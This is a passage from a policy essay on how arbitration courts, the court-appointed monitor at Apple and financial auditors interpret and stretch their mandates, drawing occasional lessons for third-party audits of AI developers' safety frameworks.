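Section 34 also leaves some doubt about what a court can do once it finds a fault. The court may set the award aside or, at a party's request, pause the case so that the arbitrators can remove the fault, but the section does not mention changing the award. In 2021, in *National Highways Authority of India v. M. Hakeem*, the Supreme Court held that judges had no power to change an award. The Delhi High Court continued to alter some awards, often by removing interest or a single claim and calling the result a "partial setting aside".

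Five Supreme Court judges reconsidered the question in *Gayatri Balasamy v. ISG Novasoft Technologies Limited* (2025). One issue was whether the power to set an award aside includes a smaller power to modify it. A majority held that it does, within limits. Judges may change a part of an award that they can separate from the rest, correct clerical and similarly obvious errors, and adjust interest that accrues after the award.

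The practical case for this power is good, since few parties would want to start a new arbitration just to correct an arithmetic error. But a power to set an award aside does not obviously include a power to modify it, because a court that changes the interest rate decides part of the dispute instead of leaving it undecided. An ICSID committee may annul an award but not modify it. *Gayatri Balasamy* widened the remedy without changing the grounds, and since Parliament had not added a power to modify, the change looks like drift, however sensible the result.

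The government has also considered changing who hears challenges. A draft bill would let arbitration institutions provide in their rules for an "appellate arbitral tribunal", which could decide challenges to awards instead of the courts, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *2024 Year in Review* (2025). Critics doubt that the proposal strikes the right balance between party choice and court supervision. Parties could choose who reviews an award, which they cannot do under section 34, and arbitrators might be less inclined than a judge to correct another arbitrator's reading of a contract.

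## Limits on court review in the United States and England

India's Parliament tried to stop judges from reviewing the merits of arbitration awards by expressly banning it. American federal law relies on a short list of grounds for setting awards aside and provides no appeal on questions of law. England also has narrow grounds, but a party that thinks the arbitrators got the law wrong can ask a judge for permission to appeal. Comparing the United States and England helps to show whether there is less pressure to widen narrow grounds when parties have another way to challenge legal mistakes.

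### The American grounds and one that Congress did not list

The Federal Arbitration Act dates from 1925 and covers contracts that involve interstate or foreign commerce. Section 10, as reproduced in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024), lets a federal court vacate an award if:

- a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means
- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial
- the arbitrators refused to postpone a hearing for good reason, refused to hear important evidence, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights
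- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no final and definite award

Section 11 lets the court correct obvious miscalculations, mistaken descriptions, faults of form and rulings on matters nobody submitted. This gives American judges an express power to make small corrections, a power India's Supreme Court had to infer. Neither section mentions ordinary mistakes of law.

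The courts nevertheless developed a ground for vacating some awards from a remark in *Wilko v. Swan* (1953). The Supreme Court let a customer sue a stockbroker in court although he had agreed to arbitrate, partly because arbitration would have weakened the protection that securities law gives investors. In explaining this, it said that federal courts do not review arbitrators' interpretations of the law for error, "in contrast to manifest disregard". The Court was describing how little judges could do about a bad award, but federal appeals courts later treated the exception as a ground for vacating awards. In the usual version, the arbitrators must have known of a clear rule that governed the case and chosen to ignore it. *The Mess of Manifest Disregard* (Aragaki, 2009) calls it a common-law exception to the grounds in the Act.

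Strictly applied, this test requires little review of the merits. An arbitrator who knows that a rule is binding and refuses to apply it has broken the parties' agreement, whatever result the rule would have produced. But arbitrators rarely admit to ignoring the law, and many American awards give no reasons. A judge usually has to infer the refusal from how wrong the award looks, and so must first decide the legal question.

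The ground rarely succeeded, at least in New York. In *Duferco v. Klaveness* (2003), the federal appeals court there counted at least 48 cases since 1960 in which it had applied the test, and it had vacated all or part of the award in four of them. The count covers one court and one ground, so it is weak evidence of how often American courts vacate awards in general. But it suggests that judges can add a ground for vacating awards without legislative approval, which is drift, and still use it sparingly.

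### Hall Street: the parties cannot add grounds

In 2008 the US Supreme Court considered whether parties to an arbitration could agree to widen a court's review of the award. Hall Street, a landlord, wanted its tenant Mattel to pay for cleaning up a factory site in Oregon where an industrial solvent had got into the well water. During the lawsuit they agreed to arbitrate this claim. Their agreement, which the judge approved as a court order, required the court to vacate or correct the award if the arbitrator made an error of law or if substantial evidence did not support his findings.

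The lease made the tenant, Mattel, responsible for breaches of environmental law. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel because he thought an Oregon statute on testing drinking water was a human health law rather than an environmental one. The judge held that this was a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street. Mattel argued on appeal that the judge had no power to review the award for legal error.

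The Supreme Court agreed with Mattel on that point by six votes to three. The majority opinion, available on FindLaw, relies mainly on the text. Section 9 says that a court "must grant" an order confirming an award unless one of the listed exceptions applies. When Congress wanted to let the parties choose a different rule, as in the section on appointing arbitrators, it said so. The listed exceptions also concern extreme conduct such as fraud, and the majority did not think a mistake of law belonged with them. It feared that wider review would turn arbitration into a prelude to a longer court case.

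Justice Stevens replied in dissent that Congress had limited the grounds for review to protect arbitration from hostile judges. He saw no reason to use that protection against two parties who had freely agreed to more review. The objection is a good one, because finality is usually defended on the ground that the parties chose it, and these parties had not. The majority admitted that it did not know whether its ruling would drive people away from arbitration. But it thought that only Congress could change the mandate of a court acting under the Act, so the parties could not widen that mandate by agreement, even openly.

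The majority left open whether state law might permit wider review, and whether a judge's power to manage a lawsuit might justify the order in this case. It also did not settle what "manifest disregard" meant in *Wilko*. It said the phrase might have named a new ground for review or might have referred collectively to the grounds in section 10.

### What counts as exceeding powers

Federal appeals courts soon disagreed about whether manifest disregard had survived *Hall Street*. In November 2008 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan and two neighbouring states, continued to apply it because it read *Hall Street* as barring only grounds added by contract. The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, rejected that reading because the Supreme Court had called the listed grounds exclusive (Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Manifest Disregard after Hall Street*, 2009). The Eighth and Eleventh Circuits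 also rejected manifest disregard as a separate ground. The Second Circuit, in New York, kept it as an interpretation of the listed grounds, and the Ninth, in the west, treats it as a way for arbitrators to exceed their powers. The Fourth Circuit held in 2012 that it survived either as a separate ground or as an interpretation of the listed grounds.

In 2010 the Supreme Court expressly left open whether manifest disregard of the law survives as a ground for setting aside an award, and it does not appear to have decided the question since. A losing party in New York can therefore make an argument that a federal court in Texas would refuse to hear. Treating manifest disregard as a form of excess of powers also makes the drift beyond the statute harder to see, because the judge no longer has to defend a ground that the statute does not contain.

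The U.S. Supreme Court considered when arbitrators exceed their powers in *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010). Customers accused shipping companies of fixing prices and wanted class arbitration, in which one proceeding decides the claims of many people. Both sides told the arbitrators that they had never reached an agreement on class arbitration, but the arbitrators allowed it anyway. Five justices held that the arbitrators had exceeded their powers by imposing their own view of good policy instead of interpreting and enforcing the contract. Three dissenters answered that the parties had asked the arbitrators to decide this question and the arbitrators had done so.

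*Oxford Health v. Sutter* (2013) limited the effect of that decision. An arbitrator had allowed a doctor to bring class claims against a health insurer because he thought the arbitration clause permitted it. The insurer argued that he, too, had exceeded his powers. All nine justices disagreed, holding that a court may ask only whether the arbitrator even arguably interpreted the contract, not whether he interpreted it correctly. They said they were not endorsing his interpretation, but they did not go through its faults as the ICSID committee did in *CMS*.

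American courts will therefore uphold an award if the arbitrator misread the contract, but may set it aside if the arbitrator did not interpret the contract at all. ICSID annulment committees draw a similar line between misapplying the law and failing to apply it, but they keep changing where that line falls. The American rule is more stable, probably because the Supreme Court can bind all lower federal courts.

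### Limiting the arbitrators instead of instructing the court

Five months after *Hall Street*, the Supreme Court of California approved a way to get the wider review under state law in *Cable Connection, Inc. v. DIRECTV, Inc.* (2008). Dealers who sold equipment for the satellite broadcaster DIRECTV claimed that it had withheld commissions. Their contract denied the arbitrators any power to make mistakes "of law or legal reasoning" and allowed a court to vacate or correct an award that contained one.

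The argument starts from California's arbitration statute, which, like the federal one, lets a court intervene when arbitrators exceed their powers. Arbitrators get their powers from the contract, so if the contract denies them the power to make legal errors, any legal error exceeds their powers, and the court can correct it under this existing statutory ground.

Lower courts in California had refused to enforce such clauses, mainly because full review would bring back the expense and delay that arbitration is supposed to avoid. The state's Supreme Court replied that the parties are entitled to give up those advantages. It added that California courts had been able to review awards in public construction contract disputes for legal error since 1979, without apparent problems. The court accepted the clause and reviewed the merits. It found that two of the three arbitrators had misapplied the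 law when they allowed the dealers to bring a class arbitration, and it returned the question to the arbitrators.

The court insisted on explicit wording. A clause that merely tells arbitrators to apply California law is not enough, because they may have the power to apply it "wrongly as well as rightly". Under the Californian approach, a reviewer may not infer a wider mandate from a general duty to act lawfully. India's Supreme Court took the opposite view of such a duty in *Saw Pipes*.

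Texas followed in 2011. Margaret Quinn, a vice president at the clothing distributor Nafta Traders, won about $194,000 in an arbitration over sex discrimination, more than half of it for her lawyers' fees. The company's employee handbook denied the arbitrator authority to make a decision containing "a reversible error of state or federal law". In *Nafta Traders, Inc. v. Quinn* (FindLaw), the Texas Supreme Court held that this allowed a judge to review the award for such errors. It criticised *Hall Street* for hardly discussing whether an arbitrator had exceeded their powers, the one federal ground for overturning an award that depends on what the parties agreed. Quinn objected that the arrangement was one-sided, but the court thought review would help whichever party the arbitrator had wronged. That is true in principle, though an employer can usually better afford to go to court after an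 arbitration.

The Texas court required a sufficient record of the arbitration, and the losing side must have raised its objections at the time, as in a trial. If the record does not show an error, the judge must presume the award correct. Parties who want a judge to correct legal errors therefore have to give up some of the informality that makes arbitration cheap. The court also barred parties from inventing a standard of review that courts do not otherwise use. It counted three states that allowed agreements for wider review and five that did not.

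Texas allows parties to expressly authorise wider court review of an arbitration award, but judges may not widen it on their own initiative. In *Hoskins v. Hoskins* (2016), a man who had lost an arbitration against his family relied on *Nafta* to ask the court that had decided it to vacate the award for manifest disregard of the law. Bracewell's *Manifest Disregard for the Law is Not a Ground* explains that the court refused because the state's statute did not let judges add grounds, and because the agreement in *Nafta* had expressly limited the arbitrator's authority.

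A developer could write a safety framework that has the same effect, perhaps by accident. Suppose the framework in the invented example said that no officer has authority to release a model with dangerous hacking ability unless it has stronger safeguards. The officer who approved the model on a score of 18% may then have lacked that authority, and an auditor who checks only compliance would have to decide whether the model actually had that ability. This is an inference from the two cases, and no audit law addresses this question.

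### The English grounds

England's Arbitration Act 1996 separates three kinds of challenge. Under section 67, a party can argue that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, for example because the parties never agreed to arbitrate. Section 68 covers serious irregularities that cause the applicant substantial injustice, including a tribunal "exceeding its powers". Section 69 allows an appeal on a point of English law.

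The parties can exclude the appeal on law but not the other two challenges. If they keep it, the losing side needs the other side's agreement or the court's permission to appeal. A judge may grant permission only if the tribunal was asked to decide the legal question and the answer will substantially affect a party's rights. The decision must also be obviously wrong, or the question must be of general public importance and the decision open to serious doubt. Finally, it must be just and proper for a court to intervene. The judge takes the facts as the tribunal found them.

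The leading case on the boundary between these sections is *Lesotho Highlands Development Authority v Impregilo SpA and others* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Three arbitrators in London had decided a dispute over a construction contract governed by the law of Lesotho. They ordered the public authority that had commissioned the work to pay in European currencies, with interest for the period before the award. The authority argued that the contract had removed the arbitrators' power to do either, and that they had therefore exceeded their powers within the meaning of section 68.

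The Lords held that the arbitrators had at most made a mistake in using a power they had. The authority's argument was respectable, because the Act gives arbitrators these powers only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. But interpreting the contract was the arbitrators' job. According to Litigation Letter's *Interference by the court*, an error of law is not an excess of power, even when the arbitrators misinterpret their own powers under the contract.

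A different answer would also have made the limits on appeals pointless. The contract used the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which excluded an appeal under section 69 (Estates Gazette's *Lesotho Highlands Development Authority v Impregilo SpA and others*). If every misreading of a contract exceeded the arbitrators' powers, the authority could have used section 68 to get back the appeal it had given up. The Lords addressed this overlap between the sections directly (Mondaq's *Challenging Arbitral Awards*, 2005).

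### How often English challenges succeed

*The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) has the latest figures. It tracks applications from the court's last two legal years up to about October 2025.

| | Section 67, 2023–24 | Section 67, 2024–25 | Section 68, 2023–24 | Section 68, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 24 | 21 | 39 | 48 |
| Succeeded, at least in part | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
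| Dismissed or unsuccessful | 10 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Settled, stayed, dropped or transferred | 6 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| Pending | 5 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

The court describes the success rate as low, and no challenge from 2024–25 under either section had succeeded. But judges can dismiss a hopeless application on paper within months, while a strong one takes longer, so early results understate a year's final success rate. In the older group, judges had decided 15 irregularity challenges, of which eight succeeded in part. Those eight were a fifth of all the applications filed. The figures do not separate excess of powers from other irregularities, such as an unfair hearing, so they cannot show whether judges have kept to *Lesotho*.

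Appeals on law are more common. The court received 73 applications under section 69 in 2024–25, up from 53 the year before. Judges had refused permission in 21 and granted it in 18. The court had decided only two of those 18 appeals, and both failed. Decisions on permission took 118 days on average, which is a long wait for a winning party that is owed money.

### The 2025 reform of jurisdiction challenges

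Until recently, a party that disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction could argue the whole question again in court. The law firm CMS traces this right to a full rehearing to the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Dallah v. Pakistan*, and reports complaints that it gave losing parties a second chance to argue their case. In an example from Ravi Aswani and Valya Georgieva in the New Law Journal, a tribunal awarded $70 million after a week of evidence. The losing side then brought new documents and witnesses to court, and the judge reached substantially different conclusions.

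The Arbitration Act 2025 authorises rules of court that restrict what the judge may consider when the tribunal has already ruled on its jurisdiction and the objecting party took part in the arbitration. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Arbitration Act 2025* sets out the restrictions. A party cannot raise a new objection unless, during the arbitration, it did not know of the objection and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A similar diligence test applies to new evidence. The court must not rehear evidence that the tribunal heard. According to Edwin Coe's *Arbitration Reformed*, a judge can depart from all of these restrictions in the interests of justice.

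The new rules cover only arbitrations that began on or after 1 August 2025 (Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review*, 2026), so the court's statistics do not yet reflect them. Parliament did not change the ground for challenge, so the judge still decides whether the tribunal had jurisdiction, but now usually has to do so from the material the tribunal saw.

A mandate for an AI audit could restrict evidence in the same way. If the reviewer in the invented example could use only the evidence the developer had when it released the model, the reviewer could not use the repeat test that produced 23% and would find it much harder to substitute its own answer. The restriction is easier to defend in arbitration, where both parties had a chance to present their evidence the first time. The people a dangerous model might harm had no such chance, and a repeat test may be the only way to discover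 that the developer's test was too weak.

### Whether a separate appeal relieves the pressure

There is some evidence that England's appeal on law protects its narrower grounds. More applicants use section 69, the appeal on law, than section 68, so many complaints about legal mistakes are brought as appeals. Judges can also refuse to stretch "exceeding its powers" without implying that English law never corrects an arbitrator's mistake. English courts have not needed a doctrine of manifest disregard. The American Act, the ICSID Convention and the Indian statute offered no appeal on law, and some reviewers under each developed an exception for especially bad legal errors.

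But the right to appeal on law under section 69 has not stopped parties from trying the narrow grounds. Applications that combine sections 68 and 69 made up about 3% of the Commercial Court's new claims in 2024–25, roughly as many as those under section 68 alone. *Arbitration Act 1996*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, still warns clients against presenting arguments on the merits as complaints about jurisdiction or procedure. The losing party in *Lesotho*, which had no appeal on law, alleged that the tribunal had exceeded its powers. Pressure on the narrow grounds may therefore be greatest where the parties have excluded section 69.

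Courts can also limit their review without a separate appeal on law. The US Supreme Court kept excess of powers narrow in *Oxford Health* without one, and England's requirement of substantial injustice would discourage weak challenges even without section 69. A separate appeal probably has a modest effect, diverting some complaints and making it easier for a judge to reject the rest.

If the same holds for AI audits, the FRONTIER Act's two reviews would put less pressure on a compliance auditor to judge the adequacy of the safeguards than Illinois's single audit would. Under the Act, an auditor who learned of the 23% could leave that judgment to the licensed verifier, provided the developer was large enough to need one. An auditor in Illinois would know that no other reviewer was required to examine the safeguards.

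## The antitrust monitor at Apple

A corporate monitor works inside a company for months or years and keeps deciding whom to interview and what to read next, unlike a judge reviewing an arbitration award, who examines a finished document. Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had worked on four earlier monitorships, was Apple's monitor from 2013 to 2015. A court had limited him to the company's antitrust policies and training, and within weeks Apple accused him of exceeding that limit.

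### What the court told the monitor to do

In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had helped five large publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. The Justice Department and 33 states and territories had brought the case. They first asked for a monitor who would spend ten years checking Apple's compliance with the whole judgment as well as its internal policies.

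In *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al*, Cote (2014) recounts that she would have preferred no monitor. She invited Apple to show that its own reforms made one unnecessary, and found its evidence inadequate. But she gave the monitor a smaller task than the plaintiffs wanted, because a general check on compliance could be "very expensive and intrusive". She set a two-year term, which she could extend.

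The Southern District of New York's *Plaintiff United States' Final Judgment and Plaintiff States' Order Entering Permanent Injunction* (2013) required the monitor to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and procedures were "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations", and whether its training was "sufficiently comprehensive and effective". He had to judge both as they stood 90 days after his appointment, report every six months and recommend any improvements needed. If he came across evidence that Apple was breaking antitrust law, he had to pass it to the plaintiffs and investigate no further.

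This mandate was narrow in subject, but it allowed the monitor to go beyond procedural review. He had to judge the quality of Apple's policies to decide whether they were reasonably designed. He could not judge whether Apple's business deals were lawful.

The monitor's access was much wider than the questions he was appointed to answer. In connection with his duties, he could interview "any Apple personnel", who could have a lawyer present, and copy "any documents". Apple had to pay him on terms that the Justice Department approved. If Apple objected to his conduct, it had ten days to complain in writing to the plaintiffs, and could then go to the judge.

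The plaintiffs proposed two candidates and Apple objected to both. Cote interviewed them and appointed Bromwich on 16 October 2013. He was not an antitrust specialist, so he brought in a lawyer who was.

### Apple's objections and the answers

Six days after his appointment, Bromwich asked to meet directors and senior executives in November. Apple objected to the timing and scope of these requests in a letter to the plaintiffs. It argued that the interviews were premature because Bromwich had to assess its policies as they stood after 90 days. Bromwich replied that he wanted introductory meetings of an hour or less. Cote later called Apple's reading strained, because the 90 days were meant to give Apple time to rewrite its policies and a monitor would need the same period to learn how the company worked.

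Cote had the better argument, because the injunction specified the date of the policies to be reviewed but not when the monitor should start. Apple's lawyer had also told Bromwich in early November that the company did not expect him to wait until January. By mid-January, Apple had let him interview 11 people, seven of them lawyers, for 13 hours in all, and had given him 303 pages of documents.

The two sides also fought over money. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,100 an hour for himself, or $1,265 with a 15% administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for the antitrust lawyer. Apple offered $800 and $700. Bromwich refused to negotiate, arguing that a monitored company should not set its monitor's pay. He billed about $138,000 for his first two weeks.

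Apple argued that hourly pay gave Bromwich a reason to prolong and widen his work. Cote answered that his pay did not depend on his findings and that the injunction let Apple challenge wasteful work. The Justice Department offered to renegotiate the fee, and the rate fell to $1,000 an hour after mediation. Unlike AI auditors who want a developer's next contract, Bromwich could earn more from an extra interview without risking the loss of a client, because Apple paid him but could not dismiss him.

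Apple complained about Cote's private interview with Bromwich before his appointment and her proposal, in November, that he brief her privately every month. She dropped the proposal within days of Apple's objection. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015) gives some reason to take the complaint seriously. Bromwich had told Apple that his private conversations with Cote gave him the impression that he should "get off to a fast start", and that he gave this far more weight than the parts of the court record Apple relied on. A company cannot hold a reviewer to a mandate if the person who wrote it explains it to the reviewer in private.

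Bromwich also wrote directly to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and later to the whole board, asking for a relationship "unfiltered through outside counsel". He believed Apple was using its lawyers as a shield. The companies he had monitored before had all agreed to a monitor, and even the plaintiffs conceded that he had expected Apple to be just as submissive.

Apple accused the monitor of seeking interviews that had nothing to do with antitrust compliance and of claiming authority over the company's "tone" and "culture". Judge Cote replied that the injunction defined his duties and that Apple should use the complaints procedure if it thought he had exceeded them.

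In December 2013 Apple asked Judge Denise Cote to suspend the monitorship. The monitor, Michael Bromwich, defended himself in a sworn declaration, which the plaintiffs filed with their own arguments against Apple. Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him, saying he had taken sides. She refused both requests in January 2014, reasoning that if a monitor could be disqualified for answering an attack, a company could remove any monitor by attacking him.

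### The appeal court sets limits

Apple appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. One of the court's judges briefly halted the monitor's work until a three-judge panel could hear Apple's request for a longer suspension, according to MacTech (2014).

The panel discovered at the hearing that the two sides read the injunction quite differently. They disagreed on whether Bromwich could demand any document and question executives on any subject, regardless of relevance to his task, and on whether he could investigate new violations of the law. The government's lawyer then accepted the narrow reading on both points.

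The Second Circuit panel adopted that answer on 10 February 2014 in *United States of America v. Apple Inc* (2014). Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance programmes were appropriate and whether Apple communicated them effectively to its staff. He could not investigate whether the staff were obeying the law, and his interviews and document requests had to be relevant to his task. The panel refused to suspend him, on the understanding that he would stay within these limits.

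Sheedy (2014), in *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In "Losing" Appellate Challenge*, pointed out that Apple lost the motion but partly succeeded in limiting the monitor. The order changed the injunction little, because the injunction already barred the monitor from investigating violations and tied access to the monitor's duties. The order mainly stopped anyone from reading the phrase "any documents" in isolation.

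In May 2015 a different panel of the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich. The panel nonetheless called it "remarkable" that an arm of the court would litigate for one side before the court he served, and said his filing through the plaintiffs was the opposite of best practice. But it could consider only whether Cote had abused her discretion on the evidence she had at the time, which did not include his later billing records. It did not decide whether she had allowed his mandate to grow, because the 2014 order had since fixed the mandate's limits.

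The judges objected to the arrangement around Bromwich's hourly fee, but they did not think the fee itself disqualified him, since any replacement would also need paying. He had to agree his fee with Apple's opponents, who had nominated him. Apple could see the hourly rate as a reason for him to start early, add interviews and extend the monitorship, but every complaint threatened the income of a powerful court's agent. The judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They made no finding that money had influenced him.

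Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple, because it had taken the 90-day argument to Cote only when the period was almost over and had waited nearly two months to bring up the monitor's fee. The criticism is largely fair, because Cote responded quickly once she knew about a problem. But Apple had to complain first to the parties that had chosen the monitor, which may have made the complaint procedure look less useful than it was.

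### What the monitor found

Bromwich (2014), in *Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, said Apple had made a promising start but had given him too little information for a full assessment. He said relations had improved since February, largely because of Apple's new internal contact and changes in its outside lawyers. He interviewed 36 people in the next six months and 32 in the six after that.

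Apple and Bromwich continued to argue about scope after the appeal court's order. In May 2014 a magistrate judge rejected Apple's challenge to Bromwich's choice of interviewees. Apple later refused to give him blank personnel evaluation forms and its general procedures for internal investigations, because they did not relate solely to antitrust. He answered that a company's system of rewards and discipline cannot be split by subject, and that Apple had never used its new antitrust investigation procedure, so he had to look at the general one.

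Apple and Bromwich also disagreed over a risk assessment, in which Apple was to identify where its business was most likely to break antitrust law. Apple did the assessment but withheld the results as confidential legal advice. Bromwich agreed to accept a description of the process and the resulting changes instead. Apple then denied having promised to say which changes came from the assessment.

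Bromwich's *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (October 2015) concluded that Apple's antitrust compliance programme was substantially stronger than when he arrived. Apple had begun with no formal antitrust procedures. It now had a set that he considered reasonably designed "at least on paper", but it had not told him whether or how it had used them. It had assigned an online antitrust course to about 10,000 employees since 2014, and its executives seemed more willing to seek legal advice. He still doubted that the antitrust compliance officer was independent enough, because she reported to another Apple executive.

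Cote let the monitorship expire that month, noting in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* (2015) that nobody had asked for an extension and that Apple had implemented the vast majority of the recommendations. The Justice Department, quoted by Digital Trends, was satisfied that Apple now had meaningful policies and training, which had been "obviously lacking" during the conspiracy. These judgements concern Apple's compliance programme, but we don't know whether the programme prevented any violation, and the monitor had no power to find out.

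### Drift or an unclear text

Much of the dispute arose because the monitor's mandate set narrow questions but gave him access to "any" document and employee. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have nearly the reverse, with some broad questions and restricted access. Lawyers for both sides could still disagree about the wording four months into the job, so the monitor's excessive requests don't clearly show that he was widening his mandate. Requesting a document is also not the same as reviewing its subject, and Apple gave him very little in those months. His letters to executives were a fault of conduct rather than scope, since he could approach the wrong person about a subject well within his mandate.

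Bromwich's attention to the attitudes of Apple's leaders is better evidence of drift. The injunction covered policies, procedures and training, but he also assessed whether executives were committed enough to compliance and whether the board supervised it diligently, and he recommended that both do more. He could argue that a procedure is not reasonably designed if the people at the top will ignore it, especially since Cote had found that top executives took part in the conspiracy. She had also said at a 2013 hearing that she hoped Apple would reform its culture.

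But she did not put that hope into the monitor's instructions. The government's narrow reading, which the appeal court accepted, covered whether directors and executives were learning what the policies meant. How much time they devoted to compliance is a separate question, so this looks like a mild case of rereading a ground. It seems to have done little harm. Cote praised the monitor's work after reading his reports, and Apple agreed in substance to all but one of the recommendations in his last report.

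Bromwich wanted to know how Apple had handled the antitrust issues raised by Apple Music, its streaming service. He could ask whether managers had consulted lawyers before making a deal, since that tested the compliance programme, but asking whether the deal was lawful would have meant investigating a possible violation, which was forbidden. The two questions were hard to keep apart because the same file could contain evidence on both. Apple resisted, although Bromwich eventually concluded that the episode reflected well on its executives and lawyers.

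The evidence does not establish that hourly fees caused any of this. A monitor paid by the hour might be expected to rush into interviews, but Bromwich said he had met senior managers within two weeks in all four of his earlier monitorships. He may have been following his usual practice in a case it did not suit.

### The Justice Department's rules for monitors

The Justice Department had tried to limit monitors through rules well before the Apple case. In March 2008 Craig Morford, then the acting deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum of principles for monitors whom companies accept when they settle criminal investigations. A monitor's responsibilities were to be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk that the company would repeat its misconduct. A committee was to consider the candidates, to guard against conflicts of interest and favouritism. The department's rules did not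 govern Apple's monitor, whom a judge imposed in a civil case.

Companies continued to complain about monitors. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed companies that had worked with monitors. More than half raised concerns about the monitor's cost, scope or amount of work, and were unsure how far the Justice Department would help to resolve disputes. In 2010 the department added a principle that settlements should explain its role in such disputes. The interviews took place too soon after the Morford memorandum to measure its effects, but they suggest that a general rule about scope leaves room for disagreement in particular cases.

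In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division went further. Its memorandum on selecting monitors called for a scope tailored to the misconduct, a cap on hourly rates, an approved budget, and meetings between the company, the monitor and the government at least twice a year. The company proposes candidates, and officials vet them and must approve the choice.

A cap on the hourly rate makes each hour cheaper, but the monitor still earns more by working more hours. A budget limits the total, provided that officials do not routinely approve increases. At Apple, a budget would have required an estimate of the work before the first large bill arrived, and regular meetings might have revealed the complaints sooner. A budget can also cause under-reach if a company uses up the hours by resisting requests.

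No published study appears to compare the scope or cost of monitorships before and after either memorandum. A fall in total spending would be weak evidence that the memoranda had limited monitors, because some administrations have imposed monitors more readily than others. The rule on scope would probably not have settled the argument about Apple's culture. A monitor could have cited it to justify examining the attitudes of senior executives, since these plausibly affect whether a company breaks the law again.

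## Audits in finance, hiring and online platforms

Apple's monitor had to decide for himself how much to investigate. Auditors usually follow a professional standard that governs how much evidence they gather and what kind of conclusion they give, but their work can still grow or shrink. American auditors of financial controls tested far more than their regulator had intended, while auditors of online platforms in the European Union have assessed less than the law seems to require. New York City reduced its audit of hiring software to little more than a calculation.

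### What an auditor's conclusion promises

Auditors offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion such as "in our opinion, the company complied". The EU's rules for platform audits describe this as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not missed an error or omission. For limited assurance, auditors gather less evidence, mainly by asking questions and comparing figures, and conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the company had failed to comply.

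A practitioner can also carry out agreed-upon procedures, which provide no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For the developer in the invented example, the practitioner might count the days between the hacking test and the release, and compare the score in the test log with the score in the developer's records. The findings would be "33 days" and "18% in both". Readers would have to decide for themselves whether the developer had broken its rules.

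The level of assurance is separate from the breadth of the question. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on a narrow question, such as whether the developer ran its test on time, or limited assurance on a wide one, such as whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

### Financial controls under Auditing Standard No. 2

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are checks that keep the accounts reliable, such as a rule that the employee who approves an invoice cannot also pay it. Larger companies must also have an independent auditor attest to the controls' effectiveness.

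The Act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 in March 2004. The standard required auditors to find out whether a company had a "material weakness", a flaw in its controls that left at least a reasonable possibility of a material error in its accounts. Auditors had much room to use their own judgement under the standard, but many were reluctant to do so.

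In one survey, 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion spent an average of $4.36 million and nearly 27,000 hours each on section 404 in the first year. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005), which cites the survey, the PCAOB concedes that the costs had been too high and criticises auditors who followed standard checklists that had little to do with a client's particular risks.

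The PCAOB's *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) found that most of the auditors its inspectors reviewed had begun with detailed tests of individual processes. They should have begun with controls over the whole company, because strong controls at that level can make many of the detailed tests unnecessary. Most had also audited the accounts and the controls separately, although one set of tests could often have served both.

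Auditors caused only part of the expense. The law had required companies to maintain internal controls since 1977, but many had neglected them and now had to document and repair them in a hurry.

The PCAOB also reminded auditors not to design audits to find flaws less serious than a material weakness. Auditors who did so had searched beyond the standard's purpose. But they still gave opinions on the question Congress had set, so at most the scope of their work had widened, not the scope of their conclusions.

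### Why liability leads to more tests but not more opinions

A member of the PCAOB blamed the excess work on fear, in a speech the board published (PCAOB, 2005). The accounting profession had been used to regulating itself. The new regulator inspected firms without telling them in advance what it would examine, and it published strong criticism. Its standards contained few clear lines and no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect any auditor who followed them. The speaker thought many auditors had therefore done more low-level work than necessary, while some had lost sight of the areas where fraud was most likely.

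A hypothetical example shows why an auditor might over-test. Suppose an extra test costs $5,000, and missing a material weakness would cost the audit firm $10 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost clients. The test is worth running for the firm if it has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing such a miss. If the client pays for the test, the auditor has reason to run it even when the chance is lower.

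An auditor who gives an extra opinion, such as that the finance director is honest or that an acquisition was sensible, gains little and may be sued if it turns out to be wrong. Section 404 covers the controls that should prevent or detect fraud. It does not require the auditor to decide whether anyone has committed fraud or whether the managers run the business well, so the auditor can stay silent on both. Participants in a public discussion with the regulators said auditors had become less willing to advise clients on accounting questions because they feared losing their independence or having to report a material weakness.

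The PCAOB tried to reduce this fear by promising that its inspectors would not use a compliance checklist or second-guess good-faith judgements. The same incentives could affect AI audits. For instance, the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke licences might lead verifiers to run many more tests without making their judgements any clearer.

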